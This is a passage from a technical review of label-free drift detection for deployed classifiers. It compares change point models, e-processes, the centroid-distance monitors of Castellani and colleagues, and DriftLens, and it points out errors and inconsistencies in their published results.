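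$\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm at each step, so the average time to a false alarm is $1/\alpha$ steps. The outline of the algorithm by Ackerman, Dube and Farchi sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, the customary value for a single test. Applied at each step, that would mean one false alarm every 20 batches on average. Ross's package offers averages from 370 to 50,000 steps. For a service that classifies 16,000 images a day in batches of 16, that range runs from nearly three false alarms a day to one every 50 days.

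Reducing false alarms delays the detection of real changes. Ross simulated a yes-or-no sequence in which the share of "yes" rose from 40% to 60% after 100 observations. With an average of 100 observations between false alarms, the method took 18 observations to detect the change, but it raised a false alarm before the change in 54% of runs. With an average of 1,000, it took 61 observations and raised a false alarm before the change in 8% of runs.

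A monitor also detects changes more slowly when it is new, because it has less normal data to use as a reference sample. In another of Ross's simulations, the standard deviation of normally distributed values rose from 1 to 1.5. A general-purpose version of the method took an average of 142 observations to detect the change if it came after 50 observations, and 35 if it came after 300.

The thresholds assume that values are independent as long as nothing changes, but in many image streams they aren't. A camera that films the same street for an hour produces similar batches, then a different run of similar batches after dark, and the method may treat each run as a change. Ross recommends modelling the dependence first and then testing what the model leaves unexplained. For exchange rates, he tested the differences between consecutive values. Testing differences would not suit the IBM divergences,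 because a lasting jump in a series produces only one unusual difference.

### The experiment with fifteen pairs of categories

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi compared the two tests on 15 pairs of image categories, such as animals and plants. In each run, a network trained on the first category received 120 batches of 16 images. The first 59 batches contained only the first category. Under gradual drift, the share of the second category rose in equal steps from 1/21 in batch 60 to all of batch 80. Under sudden drift, all images from batch 60 on came from the second category.

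Both tests detected the drift in every run. The table gives the average delay in batches, counting the batch in which drift began as batch 1.

| Drift and divergence | Delay, Mann–Whitney | Delay, change point model | False-alarm rate, Mann–Whitney | False-alarm rate, change point model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, Kullback–Leibler | 14.3 | 19.6 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Gradual, cosine | 12.6 | 18.1 | 0.315 | 0 |
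| Sudden, Kullback–Leibler | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.413 | 0 |
| Sudden, cosine | 5.7 | 7.0 | 0.493 | 0 |

The "false-alarm rate" in this table is the share of a run's alarms that were false, averaged over the 15 runs. The researchers counted at most one correct alarm per run, so a run with five false alarms and one correct one has a rate of 5/6. The 0.089 comes from only two runs, one with five false alarms and the other with one.

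Under gradual drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the change point model took about five batches longer than the Mann–Whitney test to raise an alarm. In that time the share of new images rose from about two thirds to over nine tenths. The network had received roughly 150 images of the new category when the change point model raised its alarm, compared with about 80 for the Mann–Whitney test. Under sudden drift the difference was little more than one batch.

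Some of the Mann–Whitney test's speed is probably luck. In the run that switched gradually from plants to fungus, it raised its alarm in batch 60, which contained less than one fungus image on average. With the cosine distance, it also raised an alarm in batch 60 of the run from music to tools, after ten false alarms in earlier batches. A test that often gives false alarms will sometimes give one just after drift begins, which then counts as a very fast detection.

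The comparison also put the Mann–Whitney test at a disadvantage because it counted a single rejection as drift, while the original method requires five in a row. Waiting for five would usually have delayed detection by at least four batches, most of the test's lead under gradual drift, but it would also have prevented some false alarms.

The false-alarm rates are imprecise. Before batch 60, the runs with gradual and sudden drift contain the same kind of data, so a test's false-alarm rate should not depend on which kind of drift comes later. Yet with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Mann–Whitney test's rate was 0.089 in one case and 0.413 in the other. Chance probably accounts for much of this gap. Across all four conditions, the Mann–Whitney test raised at least one false alarm in 26 of 60 runs, even though it could not start until its window filled at batch 40.

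The change point model raised no false alarms, a clear improvement on that, but its runs had only 59 normal batches. The researchers criticise other studies for testing detectors on streams too short to show how often false alarms would occur in practice, and the same criticism applies here. With a waiting period of 25 batches, as in their outline, the model ran about 35 tests before the drift. If false alarms came every 370 batches on average, only 9% of such runs would contain one. If $\alpha$ had been 0.05 per batch, 83% would have contained at least one, so the experiment must have used a much stricter setting.

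To weigh delay against false alarms, the researchers defined a loss. In their main comparison, each false alarm adds 0.5 to the loss. Under sudden drift, an alarm after $\Delta$ batches adds $0.5\,(1-2^{-(\Delta-1)/2})$, which is 0 for an immediate alarm, 0.25 for one in the third batch and 0.44 for one in the seventh. Missing the drift adds 0.5. The change point model had the lower average loss in all four conditions, for example 0.45 against 0.53 for gradual drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These weights treat one false alarm as being as bad as never detecting the drift. An operator of a medical classifier might well consider missing the drift worse, and the Mann–Whitney test did better in some cases when the researchers gave false alarms very little weight.

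### Limiting false alarms over a monitor's whole life

It is still common to control errors for only one test at a time. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, split the training data, a normal reference set and a new window into the same number of batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then apply a paired t-test to the differences. This accounts for distances being above zero even without drift. But the test controls errors only for a single window, so a company that ran it every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift.

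*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in a related setting, pipelines that evaluate language models. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift from one dataset and 67% from another. On streams with drift, 16 and 10 of its 60 detections, respectively, came before the change. An alternative method, the e-process, raised false alarms on about 3% of streams without drift and still detected between 83% and 100% of the drifts.

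An e-process works like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis of no drift. Suppose that, without drift, a batch's divergence is equally likely to be above or below some reference median. Each divergence above the median multiplies the balance by 1.5, and each one below multiplies it by 0.5. Without drift, the expected balance stays at 1, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a change point model with constant $\alpha$ is certain to raise one eventually.

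The monitor reacts more slowly to drift that starts late. If drift pushes every divergence above the median from the first batch, the account passes 20 after eight batches. After 60 normal batches, the account has typically shrunk to about 0.0002, and the same drift then takes 29 batches to detect. The monitor can avoid this delay by opening new accounts later, but it must then split the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among all the accounts.

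The guarantee also depends on knowing what normal data look like. If the median comes from 100 stored divergences, the true chance of exceeding it can easily be 55%. The expected value of the account then grows by 5% with every batch, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Its betting test reuses one fixed reference set and raised false alarms on at most 1% of normal streams for each of four classifiers, which the paper reports as a measurement, not a proven bound. The paper also describes a simpler procedure, which is to run the complete monitor on 50 streams without drift, record the highest value of the statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. This accounts for repeated testing, but only in deployments no longer than the calibration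 streams.

Restarting the monitor after an alarm raises a similar problem. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that its betting test had no false alarms in its benchmark and about 20% more delay, but that the guarantee covers only the period up to the next alarm. The monitor then resets its reference data and starts again, so limiting false alarms over its whole life requires dividing the permitted error among all restarts.

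### Harmless drift

Every run of the IBM experiment introduced a category that was absent from the training data and that the network could not label correctly. All the drift was harmful, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor avoids raising an alarm when drift leaves accuracy unaffected. Castellani and colleagues nevertheless credit the method with being able to "correctly ignore virtual drifts". Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, by contrast, suggest that the monitor could catch subtle changes that a person might miss, such as a different image resolution or different sub-types of animals.

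The encoder's invariance supports the more favourable view, but the average embedding also moves whenever class shares change. Suppose a classifier is equally accurate on cats and dogs, and the average embeddings of the two classes have equal length and are at right angles. If the share of cats rises from 50% to 80%, accuracy stays the same, but the cosine distance from the training average rises from 0 to 0.14. If instead 30% of the images come from an unknown third class, at right angles to both, the distance is also 0.14, and the classifier gets all of those images wrong. An operator who sees only the distance could not tell these cases apart.

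Some operators would want both alarms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), a paper on detecting changes in class shares without labels, argues that these changes matter in themselves because they often reflect an interesting change in the process that generates the data.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, apply the same sequential test, the change point model, to the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted class. They trained classifiers on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then mixed in the missing one, suddenly or gradually. They expect the monitor to ignore most changes that don't affect the model's performance. But confidence is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. The greenhouse classifier that learned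 "below 30 °C, it survives" would probably be very confident in its wrong prediction at 2 °C, because that temperature is far from its learned boundary.

Amoukou and colleagues instead monitor estimated errors, which they substitute for the true errors in a sequential test for harmful shifts. They calibrate the threshold to keep false alarms under control even if the estimates are imperfect. In their experiments on real-world data, this worked for changes in the inputs, in class shares and over time. But an error estimator trained only on the greenhouse's summer readings would have no examples showing that seedlings die below 5 °C.

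## How can distances to class clusters replace labels during operation?

The average embedding moves whenever the class shares change. In the example with cats and dogs, a larger share of cats moved the average exactly as far as an influx of images from an unknown class. Measuring each image's distance to the nearest class cluster tells these cases apart. Suppose cats and dogs form two tight clusters of embeddings, and the centres of the clusters, called centroids, have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. A cat's embedding lies near the cat centroid however many cats arrive, so the typical distance to the nearest centroid stays small. An embedding of length 1 at right angles to both centroids is 1.41 away from each. If many images are this far from the nearest centroid, one can conclude without labelling any of them that the classifier is probably receiving images unlike those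 it learned from.

The average distance still depends partly on class shares. If cats are on average 0.4 from their centroid and dogs 0.6 from theirs, the overall average falls from 0.50 to 0.44 when the share of cats rises from 50% to 80%. This effect is smaller when the clusters are tighter and more similar in spread.

### Clustering in a learned space

Researchers first combined clusters with learned embeddings for a different purpose, which was to sort unlabelled data into groups. Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015), in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*, train an encoder and a set of centroids together. They take the encoder from an autoencoder and place the first centroids with k-means, the standard algorithm that assigns each point to its nearest centroid and then moves each centroid to the mean of its points. The embedding $z_i$ then belongs to cluster $j$, with centroid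 $\mu_j$, with probability

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|z_i-\mu_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{j'}(1+\|z_i-\mu_{j'}\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

Training moves these probabilities toward a sharper version, which the method computes by squaring each probability, dividing it by the size of the cluster and rescaling the results to add up to one. With two equally large clusters, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Embeddings therefore move closer to their nearest centroid, and the clusters tighten.

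On the MNIST digits, the best matching of clusters to digits was correct for 84.3% of images, compared with 53.5% for k-means on the pixels. Accuracy was still 79.8% when the encoder was frozen after its initial training, so most of the gain came from clustering embeddings instead of pixels. *Learning Embedding Space for Clustering From Deep Representations* (2018) has the same aim but uses a second network, which maps an autoencoder's embedding into a space where k-means works well.

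Neither method monitors a stream or raises alarms. Because neither uses labels, the clusters need not match the classes of a deployed classifier. Handwritten digits, for example, could cluster by slant or stroke width rather than by digit.

### Training a classifier to form tight clusters

Castellani and colleagues use the training labels to tie clusters to classes. To the encoder $f_e$ and the classification network $f_c$ they add one centroid $C_j$ for each of the $k$ classes. Each centroid starts at a random point in the embedding space, and training adjusts it along with the network's weights. With $e_i$ for the embedding of training example $i$ and $y_i$ for its class, the loss is the usual cross-entropy plus

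$$L_{ce} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\|e_i-C_{y_i}\|^2+\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\|e_i-C_j\|\right)\right]-\sum_{l=1}^{k}\min_{j\neq l}\,\log\|C_l-C_j\|.$$

The whole loss has four parts:

- The cross-entropy falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability.
- The squared distance pulls each embedding toward the centroid of its own class.
- The logarithm of the sum is meant to push embeddings away from the centroids of other classes.
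- The last term pushes each centroid away from its nearest neighbour.

The last term has no lower limit. Doubling the distance between two centroids lowers the loss by $2\log 2\approx 1.39$, whether the distance grows from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. The network's penalty on large weights probably stops the clusters from moving apart forever, because distant embeddings require large weights.

As printed, the push's sum over $j$ includes the embedding's own centroid. If all other centroids are far away, the pull and the push on an embedding at distance $r$ from its own centroid add up to about $r^2-r$. This is lowest at $r=0.5$, so embeddings tend to settle half a unit from their centroid instead of on top of it. A monitor can still work as long as the usual distance is stable, but this offset means that a distance has no meaning by itself, so the monitor needs reference distances from normal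 data.

Ordinary training also draws classes together, as work on neural collapse found, but often only after many extra epochs. The added terms, which Castellani and colleagues call a constraint, do this directly. They measured the effect using the generalised variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix) of validation embeddings around their centroids. The constraint reduced it by 63% to 99.95%, depending on the dataset. The clusters' width shrank less than these percentages suggest, because the determinant multiplies the variances in all three dimensions of the embedding. A 99.95% reduction makes a cluster about 3.5 times narrower in each dimension, and a 63% reduction only 1.2 times.

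### From distances to flags

After training, the centroids stay fixed. For each new input $x_i$, the monitor computes the distance from its embedding to the nearest centroid:

$$m_i = \min_j\|f_e(x_i)-C_j\|.$$

During training, the label determined which centroid an embedding belonged to. In operation, the nearest centroid takes the label's place. (If an input lands in the middle of the wrong cluster, its distance looks normal.)

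The reference distances come from a small set of normal inputs. Castellani and colleagues propose two ways to compare a new distance with these reference distances, and both flag suspicious inputs.

The z-score detector (ZSD) subtracts the mean of the reference distances from an input's distance $m_i$ and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.10. An input at distance 0.75 then has $z = 0.25/0.10 = 2.5$. If the reference distances follow a normal distribution, only 0.6% of them are at least that large. This is below the chosen level of 5%, so ZSD flags the input, as it would any input beyond a distance of about 0.66.

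The printed formula, however, defines the p-value as $\Phi(z)$, the probability of a distance *below* the observed one, and flags the input if that is less than 0.05. For the input at 0.75, $\Phi(2.5)=0.994$, so there is no flag. The formula would instead flag inputs closer than 0.34, which fit their class unusually well. Castellani and colleagues must have meant the upper tail, $1-\Phi(z)$, which matches their statement that their other detector should react only to values above the reference. Anyone who reimplements ZSD from the formula should correct it.

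The other detector, EMAD (exponential moving average detector), smooths the distances first:

$$\mu_i = 0.95\,\mu_{i-1}+0.05\,m_i,\qquad \sigma_i = 0.95\,\sigma_{i-1}+0.05\,(m_i-\mu_i)^2.$$

It flags an input if $\mu_i$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which starts at the mean of the reference distances plus one standard deviation. In the example, $\beta$ starts at 0.60. If $\beta$ stayed there, ten consecutive inputs at distance 0.75 would raise the average above it.

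But EMAD resets $\beta$ to $\mu_i+\sigma_i$ after every input that it does not flag, so the threshold rises with the average. EMAD then flags the next input only if it raises the average by more than $\sigma_i$. Since each input has a weight of 0.05 in the average, that input's distance must exceed the current average by more than $20\,\sigma_i$.

How strict this is depends on whether $\sigma_i$ is a variance or a standard deviation, and the formulas are inconsistent. The update averages squared deviations, which gives a variance, but the initial threshold uses a standard deviation. With a variance of about 0.01, an input must be further out than about 0.70 to trigger a flag. An input at 0.75 triggers one, the threshold then stops moving, and every later input at 0.75 triggers one too. With a standard deviation of 0.10, an input must be further out than 2.5, so inputs at 0.75 would never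 trigger a flag, however many arrived.

Using the variance also makes the detector depend on the scale of the embedding. If all distances were ten times as large, the average would be 5.0 and the variance 1, so the detector would not flag an input until its distance reached 25. The input now at 0.75 would be at 7.5, and the detector would miss it.

The framework can also use other tests. Castellani and colleagues ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector IKS on the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of each input's distances to all centroids, and the histogram-based detector HDDDM on the three numbers of the embedding.

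### From flags to alarms

The monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged more than a quarter of the last 50 inputs, or at least 13, because a single odd input is not drift. If a sudden drift causes it to flag every new input, the alarm comes within 13 inputs.

This vote protects well against isolated flags. If ZSD flags 5% of normal inputs, independently of each other, a window of 50 contains 2.5 flags on average, and the chance of 13 or more is below one in a million. EMAD benefits less because a single extreme distance can keep its moving average above the threshold for several inputs, so its flags tend to come in runs.

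The vote also hides drift that affects a small part of the data. Suppose one of ten equally common classes changes so much that the classifier mislabels every example of it and ZSD flags them all. Accuracy may fall by ten points, but the expected number of flags in a window is $50\times(0.10+0.90\times0.05)\approx 7$, well short of the 13 needed. With a threshold of 10% instead of 25%, six flags would be enough, but about 4% of normal windows would also reach six.

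Castellani and colleagues tried windows of 10, 25, 50 and 100 inputs and thresholds of 0, 10, 25 and 50%. A threshold of 0, where a single flag raises an alarm, caused many false alarms. A window of 100 with a threshold of 50% was too slow. A window of 50 with a threshold between 10% and 50% worked best. They found this range on the same datasets they used to evaluate the method, so the default settings may suit those datasets better than new ones.

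### The experiments

The nine datasets contain between 1,499 and 48,842 inputs. Seven are real tables with two classes, on subjects such as wines, phishing websites and handwritten digits, and two are synthetic with four classes. Castellani and colleagues shuffled the real datasets to remove any existing drift, trained on the first half of each dataset and treated the second half as an unlabelled stream. The reference distances came from the first quarter of the stream, and artificial drift began halfway through the stream.

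To produce harmful and harmless drift, they ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class, and corrupted either the most or the least informative quarter. They shuffled the values of these features for sudden drift and added noise that grew over time for gradual drift. In one synthetic dataset they moved the classes themselves. They called drift real if accuracy afterwards fell below the validation accuracy by more than the gap between training and validation accuracy. Otherwise they called it virtual and counted any alarm as an error.

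They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds and summarised the result in a score, $H$, between 0 and 1. $H$ is the harmonic mean of the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate) and the share of runs with the right outcome, which is an alarm under real drift and no alarm under virtual drift. Under real drift, a delay of $d$ inputs incurs a penalty of $(d/300)^\gamma$. A harmonic mean is 0 if either number is 0, so a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0 under real drift, and so does one that flags everything.

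Four tests on 34 combinations of dataset and drift give 136 comparisons between an encoder trained with the constraint and one trained without it. (Without it, the centroid of a class is the mean of its training embeddings.) The constraint raised the score in 79 comparisons, left it unchanged in 30 and lowered it in 27.

The earlier comparison of HDDDM on raw inputs and on an ordinary embedding used the wine dataset. The table adds results with the constraint and from the other tests on the same data. It covers sudden drift, with ten runs per cell.

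| Monitor | Constraint | Runs with harmful drift detected | Average delay (inputs) | Runs with a false alarm under harmless drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDDDM on raw inputs | – | 10 | 22.5 | 10 |
| HDDDM on the embedding | no | 10 | 39.6 | 5 |
| HDDDM on the embedding | yes | 10 | 23.4 | 3 |
| ZSD | no | 10 | 19.3 | 4 |
| ZSD | yes | 10 | 28.3 | 0 |
| EMAD | no | 0 | – | 0 |
| EMAD | yes | 10 | 13.5 | 0 |
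| IKS on distances | no | 8 | 224.0 | 0 |
| IKS on distances | yes | 10 | 94.2 | 1 |

ZSD and EMAD were right in every run with the constraint. Without it, EMAD never raised an alarm, although accuracy had dropped from 100% to 81%. The raw-input monitor was as fast as most others but could not distinguish the two kinds of drift. Its ten false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem, because its true-negative rate was identical in all ten runs. It apparently received the same normal data each time, and only the corruption differed.

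Castellani and colleagues ranked the methods by $H$ across all datasets and tested whether the differences in rank were larger than expected by chance. Over all kinds of drift, the constraint significantly improved ZSD, EMAD and IKS, but not HDDDM. The three improved tests did not differ significantly from each other.

In the separate rankings for real drift, every test did significantly better with the constraint than without it, but HDDDM on raw inputs did about as well as the constrained monitors. Under virtual drift, HDDDM on raw inputs was the worst method, and the constraint made no difference. Monitoring an embedding therefore seems to prevent false alarms with or without the constraint, while the constraint seems to restore the sensitivity to harmful drift that an ordinary embedding loses.

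In a tight cluster, the reference distances vary little, so even a small displacement stands out. But a displacement that doesn't affect the classifier stands out just as much, which is a reason not to expect fewer false alarms from tighter clusters.

### Results on the largest dataset

The supplement to another version of the paper, *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Metric Learning* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2021), lists the scores for every dataset, and they are less encouraging than those for wine. On adult, the largest dataset, sudden corruption of the most informative features lowered accuracy from 86% to 77%. With the constraint, EMAD missed this drift in all ten runs. ZSD detected it in nine runs and IKS in ten, but both also raised a false alarm in all ten runs with harmless corruption. HDDDM did best, detecting all ten harmful drifts on the constrained embedding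 and raising two false alarms. It had the same detection and false alarm counts on raw inputs, where its delay was 5 inputs, compared with 95 on the embedding.

With the constraint, ZSD also flagged most normal data as suspicious on each of the three largest datasets, where its true-negative rate was between 0.08 and 0.25. Its threshold may have tightened over these long streams because it updates its reference set using only inputs it has not flagged.

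A count of the supplement's average scores for sudden drift supports the view that the embedding and the constraint play different roles. When the most informative features were corrupted, the constraint raised the score in 27 of 36 comparisons and lowered it in 4. When the least informative features were corrupted, it raised the score in 14 of 32 and lowered it in 17. On the musk dataset, depending on the test, sudden harmless corruption led to false alarms in six to nine of ten runs with the constraint and in two to seven without it.

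### Inconsistencies in the published results

Several numbers do not fit the paper's definitions. The clearest example is musk under gradual corruption of the least informative features. Training accuracy was 100% and validation accuracy 98.8%, so by the rule of Castellani and colleagues, drift is real if accuracy falls below 97.6%. It fell to 89.4%, yet they list this case as virtual. The digit dataset digits17 has the same problem. Its training and validation accuracy were both 100%, so the rule allows no drop, but harmless corruption lowered accuracy to 99.1% when sudden and 99.4% when gradual.

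The error may be only in the labels. On musk, IKS without the constraint had the right outcome in every run and a true-negative rate of 1.00, but its score was 0.95. Only a delay penalty can explain the missing 0.05, and it applies only to real drift. The scoring program therefore seems to have treated the drift as real. It is unclear whether the drift was also treated as real in the separate rankings for real and virtual drift.

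The rule also allows larger accuracy losses for classifiers that overfit more, because its margin is the gap between training and validation accuracy. On the bank dataset the margin was 3.8 points, so a fall from 91.5% to 89.5% counted as harmless, though an operator might disagree.

Some results also appear inconsistent with the stated settings. Castellani and colleagues give the exponent of the delay penalty as $\gamma=2$. For HDDDM on one dataset, they report perfect detection, no false positives, a delay of 145.2 inputs and a score of 0.94. Those figures give a score of 0.87 with an exponent of 2 and 0.94 with an exponent of 3, so the tables probably use 3, which penalizes slow monitors less. On the moving synthetic classes, EMAD's delay was 4 inputs in all ten runs. An alarm needs 13 flags under the stated settings, so about nine flags would have had to precede the drift in every run.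 The experiment more likely used other settings.

A more serious problem is that the main table and the supplement swap some scores between the encoders with and without the constraint. This happens in at least seven comparisons on three datasets, and the main table's version always favours the constraint. One of these comparisons used phishing data whose least informative features were gradually corrupted, which lowered accuracy enough to count as real drift. In the main table, EMAD scores 0.90 with the constraint and 0.10 without it, and in the supplement these scores are reversed.

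The main table and the supplement also give conflicting results for ZSD on the phishing data, and the supplement looks more trustworthy. The normal part of a stream is the same whichever features the researchers corrupt later, so an encoder's true-negative rate should hardly depend on the corruption. For sudden drift, the supplement's rates under the two corruptions are 0.47 and 0.44 without the constraint, and 0.08 and 0.13 with it. The main table's rates are 0.08 and 0.44 without the constraint, and 0.77 and 0.13 with it.

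The total of 79 improvements is therefore uncertain. The benefit under harmful drift is better supported, since the count of 27 out of 36 already comes from the less favourable table. Castellani and colleagues' claim that the method properly ignores virtual drift has much less support, because its false alarms depend heavily on the dataset and the test.

### Artificial drift

All the drift in these experiments came from a program that corrupted a quarter of the features or moved synthetic classes. This let the researchers control how much a change mattered to the classifier, which is rarely possible with natural data, but it also made the drift easier to detect than it would be in practice.

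The gradual drift begins with a sudden shift. The noise has a mean of 1 throughout and only its standard deviation grows, from 0 to 2, so at the start it adds 1 to every value of the chosen features. Since the researchers had scaled all features to a standard deviation of 1, this is a shift of one standard deviation. HDDDM on raw inputs detected it within 5 inputs on the adult dataset, almost as soon as a detector could notice any sudden change. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow drift, which is the hardest case for a threshold that follows the data.

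Shuffling the real datasets also made consecutive inputs independent. But in a stream like the street camera's, a single unusual hour can produce 13 flags out of 50.

The tasks were also small. All the real datasets had two classes, and the embedding had three dimensions, so the results don't show how well distances to centroids work with hundreds of classes or with images. Castellani and colleagues also give only one set of accuracies and don't compare classifiers trained with and without the constraint, so an operator can't tell from the experiments whether retraining with it would make a classifier less accurate.

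### A similar monitor for small devices

*Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (Luys and Verbeke, 2025) adapts the idea to devices with little memory, such as a controller attached to a machine. The monitor stores only a mean and a variance for each class in each dimension of the embedding, or four numbers per class when the embedding has two dimensions.

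Luys and Verbeke's monitor differs from the earlier design in three ways. First, it measures the distance to the centroid of the predicted class instead of the nearest centroid. Second, it moves that centroid halfway toward each new embedding that it does not flag, then checks how far the centroid has moved from its original position. This check is meant to catch gradual drift, in which each input is close to the centroid but the centroid keeps moving. Third, its encoder comes from an autoencoder. Labels are used to choose among trained autoencoders and to train the layers after the encoder, but not to train the encoder itself, so the monitor should be less likely to miss changes that the classifier does not use.

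As in EMAD, the flagging rule compares a distance with a variance, so it depends on the scale of the embedding. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some dimension, its variance is 0.01, and more than 90% of normal inputs lie further than 0.01 from the centroid in that dimension. If the standard deviation is 2, the variance is 4, and fewer than 5% lie further than 4 from the centroid.

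Luys and Verbeke tested the monitor on vibrations from a motor with an ideal, a damaged or a misaligned bearing. The motor's speed changed abruptly three times between 10 and 30 revolutions per second. The monitor detected all three changes, after 2.7 time steps on average, without false alarms. Their comparison method, D3, trains a classifier to distinguish old from new data and signals drift if the classifier succeeds. D3 detected two changes, after 8.5 steps on average, and missed the third because it was still collecting data for retraining when the stream ended. The monitor's detection step was also 23 times faster than D3's.

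Luys and Verbeke tuned both methods on the same stream they used for the comparison. In one of the two best settings for their monitor, a single flag among the last ten inputs was enough to raise an alarm. This setting works only if normal inputs are almost never flagged, which a test with one motor and three abrupt changes can't establish. They also do not report how much accuracy the bearing classifier lost when the speed changed, so the test does not show whether the monitor can tell harmful from harmless drift.

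## How can a monitor compare whole embedding distributions, class by class?

The distance from an embedding to its nearest centroid does not indicate direction. Suppose the embeddings of a class form a ring 0.5 units from their centroid, and later all new inputs fall on one side of the ring. Every distance is still 0.5, so a monitor that tracks only distances raises no alarm, even though the average embedding of the class has moved by up to 0.5 units. To detect this change, a monitor has to compare the position and shape of the whole cluster.

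*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) introduces DriftLens, a monitor that compares whole embedding distributions class by class for classifiers of text, images and sound. It works on an already trained classifier, whereas the constraint of Castellani and colleagues requires retraining.

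### From embeddings to Gaussian distributions

DriftLens computes its reference statistics from the training set:

1. The classifier computes an embedding and a predicted class for every training input. For BERT, a text network, and the Vision Transformer, an image network, the embedding has 768 numbers.
2. The monitor groups the embeddings by predicted class. It also treats the whole set as one further group.
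3. Within each group, principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. DriftLens normally keeps 150 directions for the whole set and 75 for each class.
4. For each group, the monitor stores the mean and the covariance matrix of the shortened embeddings. Together they define a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution.

New inputs arrive in windows of fixed size. The monitor groups them by predicted class, projects their embeddings onto the stored directions and recomputes the means and covariances.

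The third step is needed because windows are small. In a window of 1,000 inputs and three classes, each class has about 333 embeddings, too few to estimate the 295,296 separate entries of a covariance matrix for 768 numbers. Keeping 75 directions reduces that number to 2,850, but the monitor can't detect changes along the discarded directions. Like an autoencoder, principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the classifier uses it. Within the class "glacier", for example, the main variation might be between summer and winter.

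### The Fréchet distance

To compare a window with the reference, DriftLens uses the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians. If $\mu_b$ and $\Sigma_b$ are the mean and covariance of the reference and $\mu_w$ and $\Sigma_w$ those of the window, it is

$$\mathrm{FDD} = \|\mu_b-\mu_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w-2\sqrt{\Sigma_b\Sigma_w}\right).$$

The first term measures how far the centre has moved, and the second how much the spread has changed. In one dimension, the second term is the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the window has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, the distance is $0.5^2+0.2^2=0.29$.

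The formula is best known from the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for image generators. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that for Gaussians it equals the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to produce the other.

The second term also responds to correlations. Suppose two numbers in an embedding each have variance 1, and their correlation rises from 0 in the reference to 0.8 in the window. Neither number's own distribution has changed, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each would find nothing, but the Fréchet distance is 0.42.

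A small share of unfamiliar inputs often changes the spread of a class's embeddings more than the mean. Suppose a class has variance 1 along some direction, and 5% of the inputs now assigned to it come from an unknown source with the same variance but a mean five units away. The class mean moves by 0.25, which adds 0.06 to the distance. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.48, which adds 0.23. A monitor that compares only average embeddings would miss most of this change.

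### Thresholds from resampled windows

As with average embeddings, the distance is above zero even without drift. For 150 independent dimensions with variance 1 and a perfectly known reference, the expected distance is about 6 for a window of 1,000 inputs and about 12 for a window of 500. Shifting the whole window's mean by one standard deviation along one dimension would add only 1. That shift would still be detectable, because the distance varies by only about 0.1 between drift-free windows of the same size. But since the expected distance depends on window size, each window size needs its own threshold.

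This bias is a serious problem when people compare image generators. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* cites a case with 2,048 dimensions in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. In a monitor, the bias largely cancels out if you set the threshold using windows of the same size.

DriftLens therefore draws 10,000 random windows from a drift-free dataset, usually the classifier's test set, and computes each window's distance from the reference. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and uses the largest remaining one as the threshold. It repeats this for every class. An earlier paper on the tool, *DriftLens* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024), uses the largest distance itself as the threshold, which makes the monitor less sensitive. In one experiment where 5% of the news articles in each window were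 unfamiliar, the monitor detected drift in 82% of windows with that threshold, compared with 100% after discarding the top 1%.

By design, about 1% of drift-free windows cause a false alarm. A service that classifies 16,000 images a day in windows of 1,000 would have a false alarm roughly every six days. An operator who also responds to the class thresholds will have more. With ten classes and independent distances, about 10% of drift-free windows would cause a false alarm.

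Greco and colleagues also tried discarding 5, 10 and 25% of the distances. The false-alarm rates were 5, 10 and 25%, as intended, on a large collection of news articles, but 10, 17 and 32% on STL-10, a smaller set of photographs. The STL-10 test set has only 2,925 images, so the 10,000 windows mostly contain the same images in different combinations, and drawing more windows can't make up for an unrepresentative test set.

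The size of the reference set mattered too. With a fifth of the STL-10 training images as the reference, 42% of drift-free windows caused a false alarm, compared with 3% for the full set. The rate was still 28% with four fifths of the images, so the number of images probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### The detection experiments

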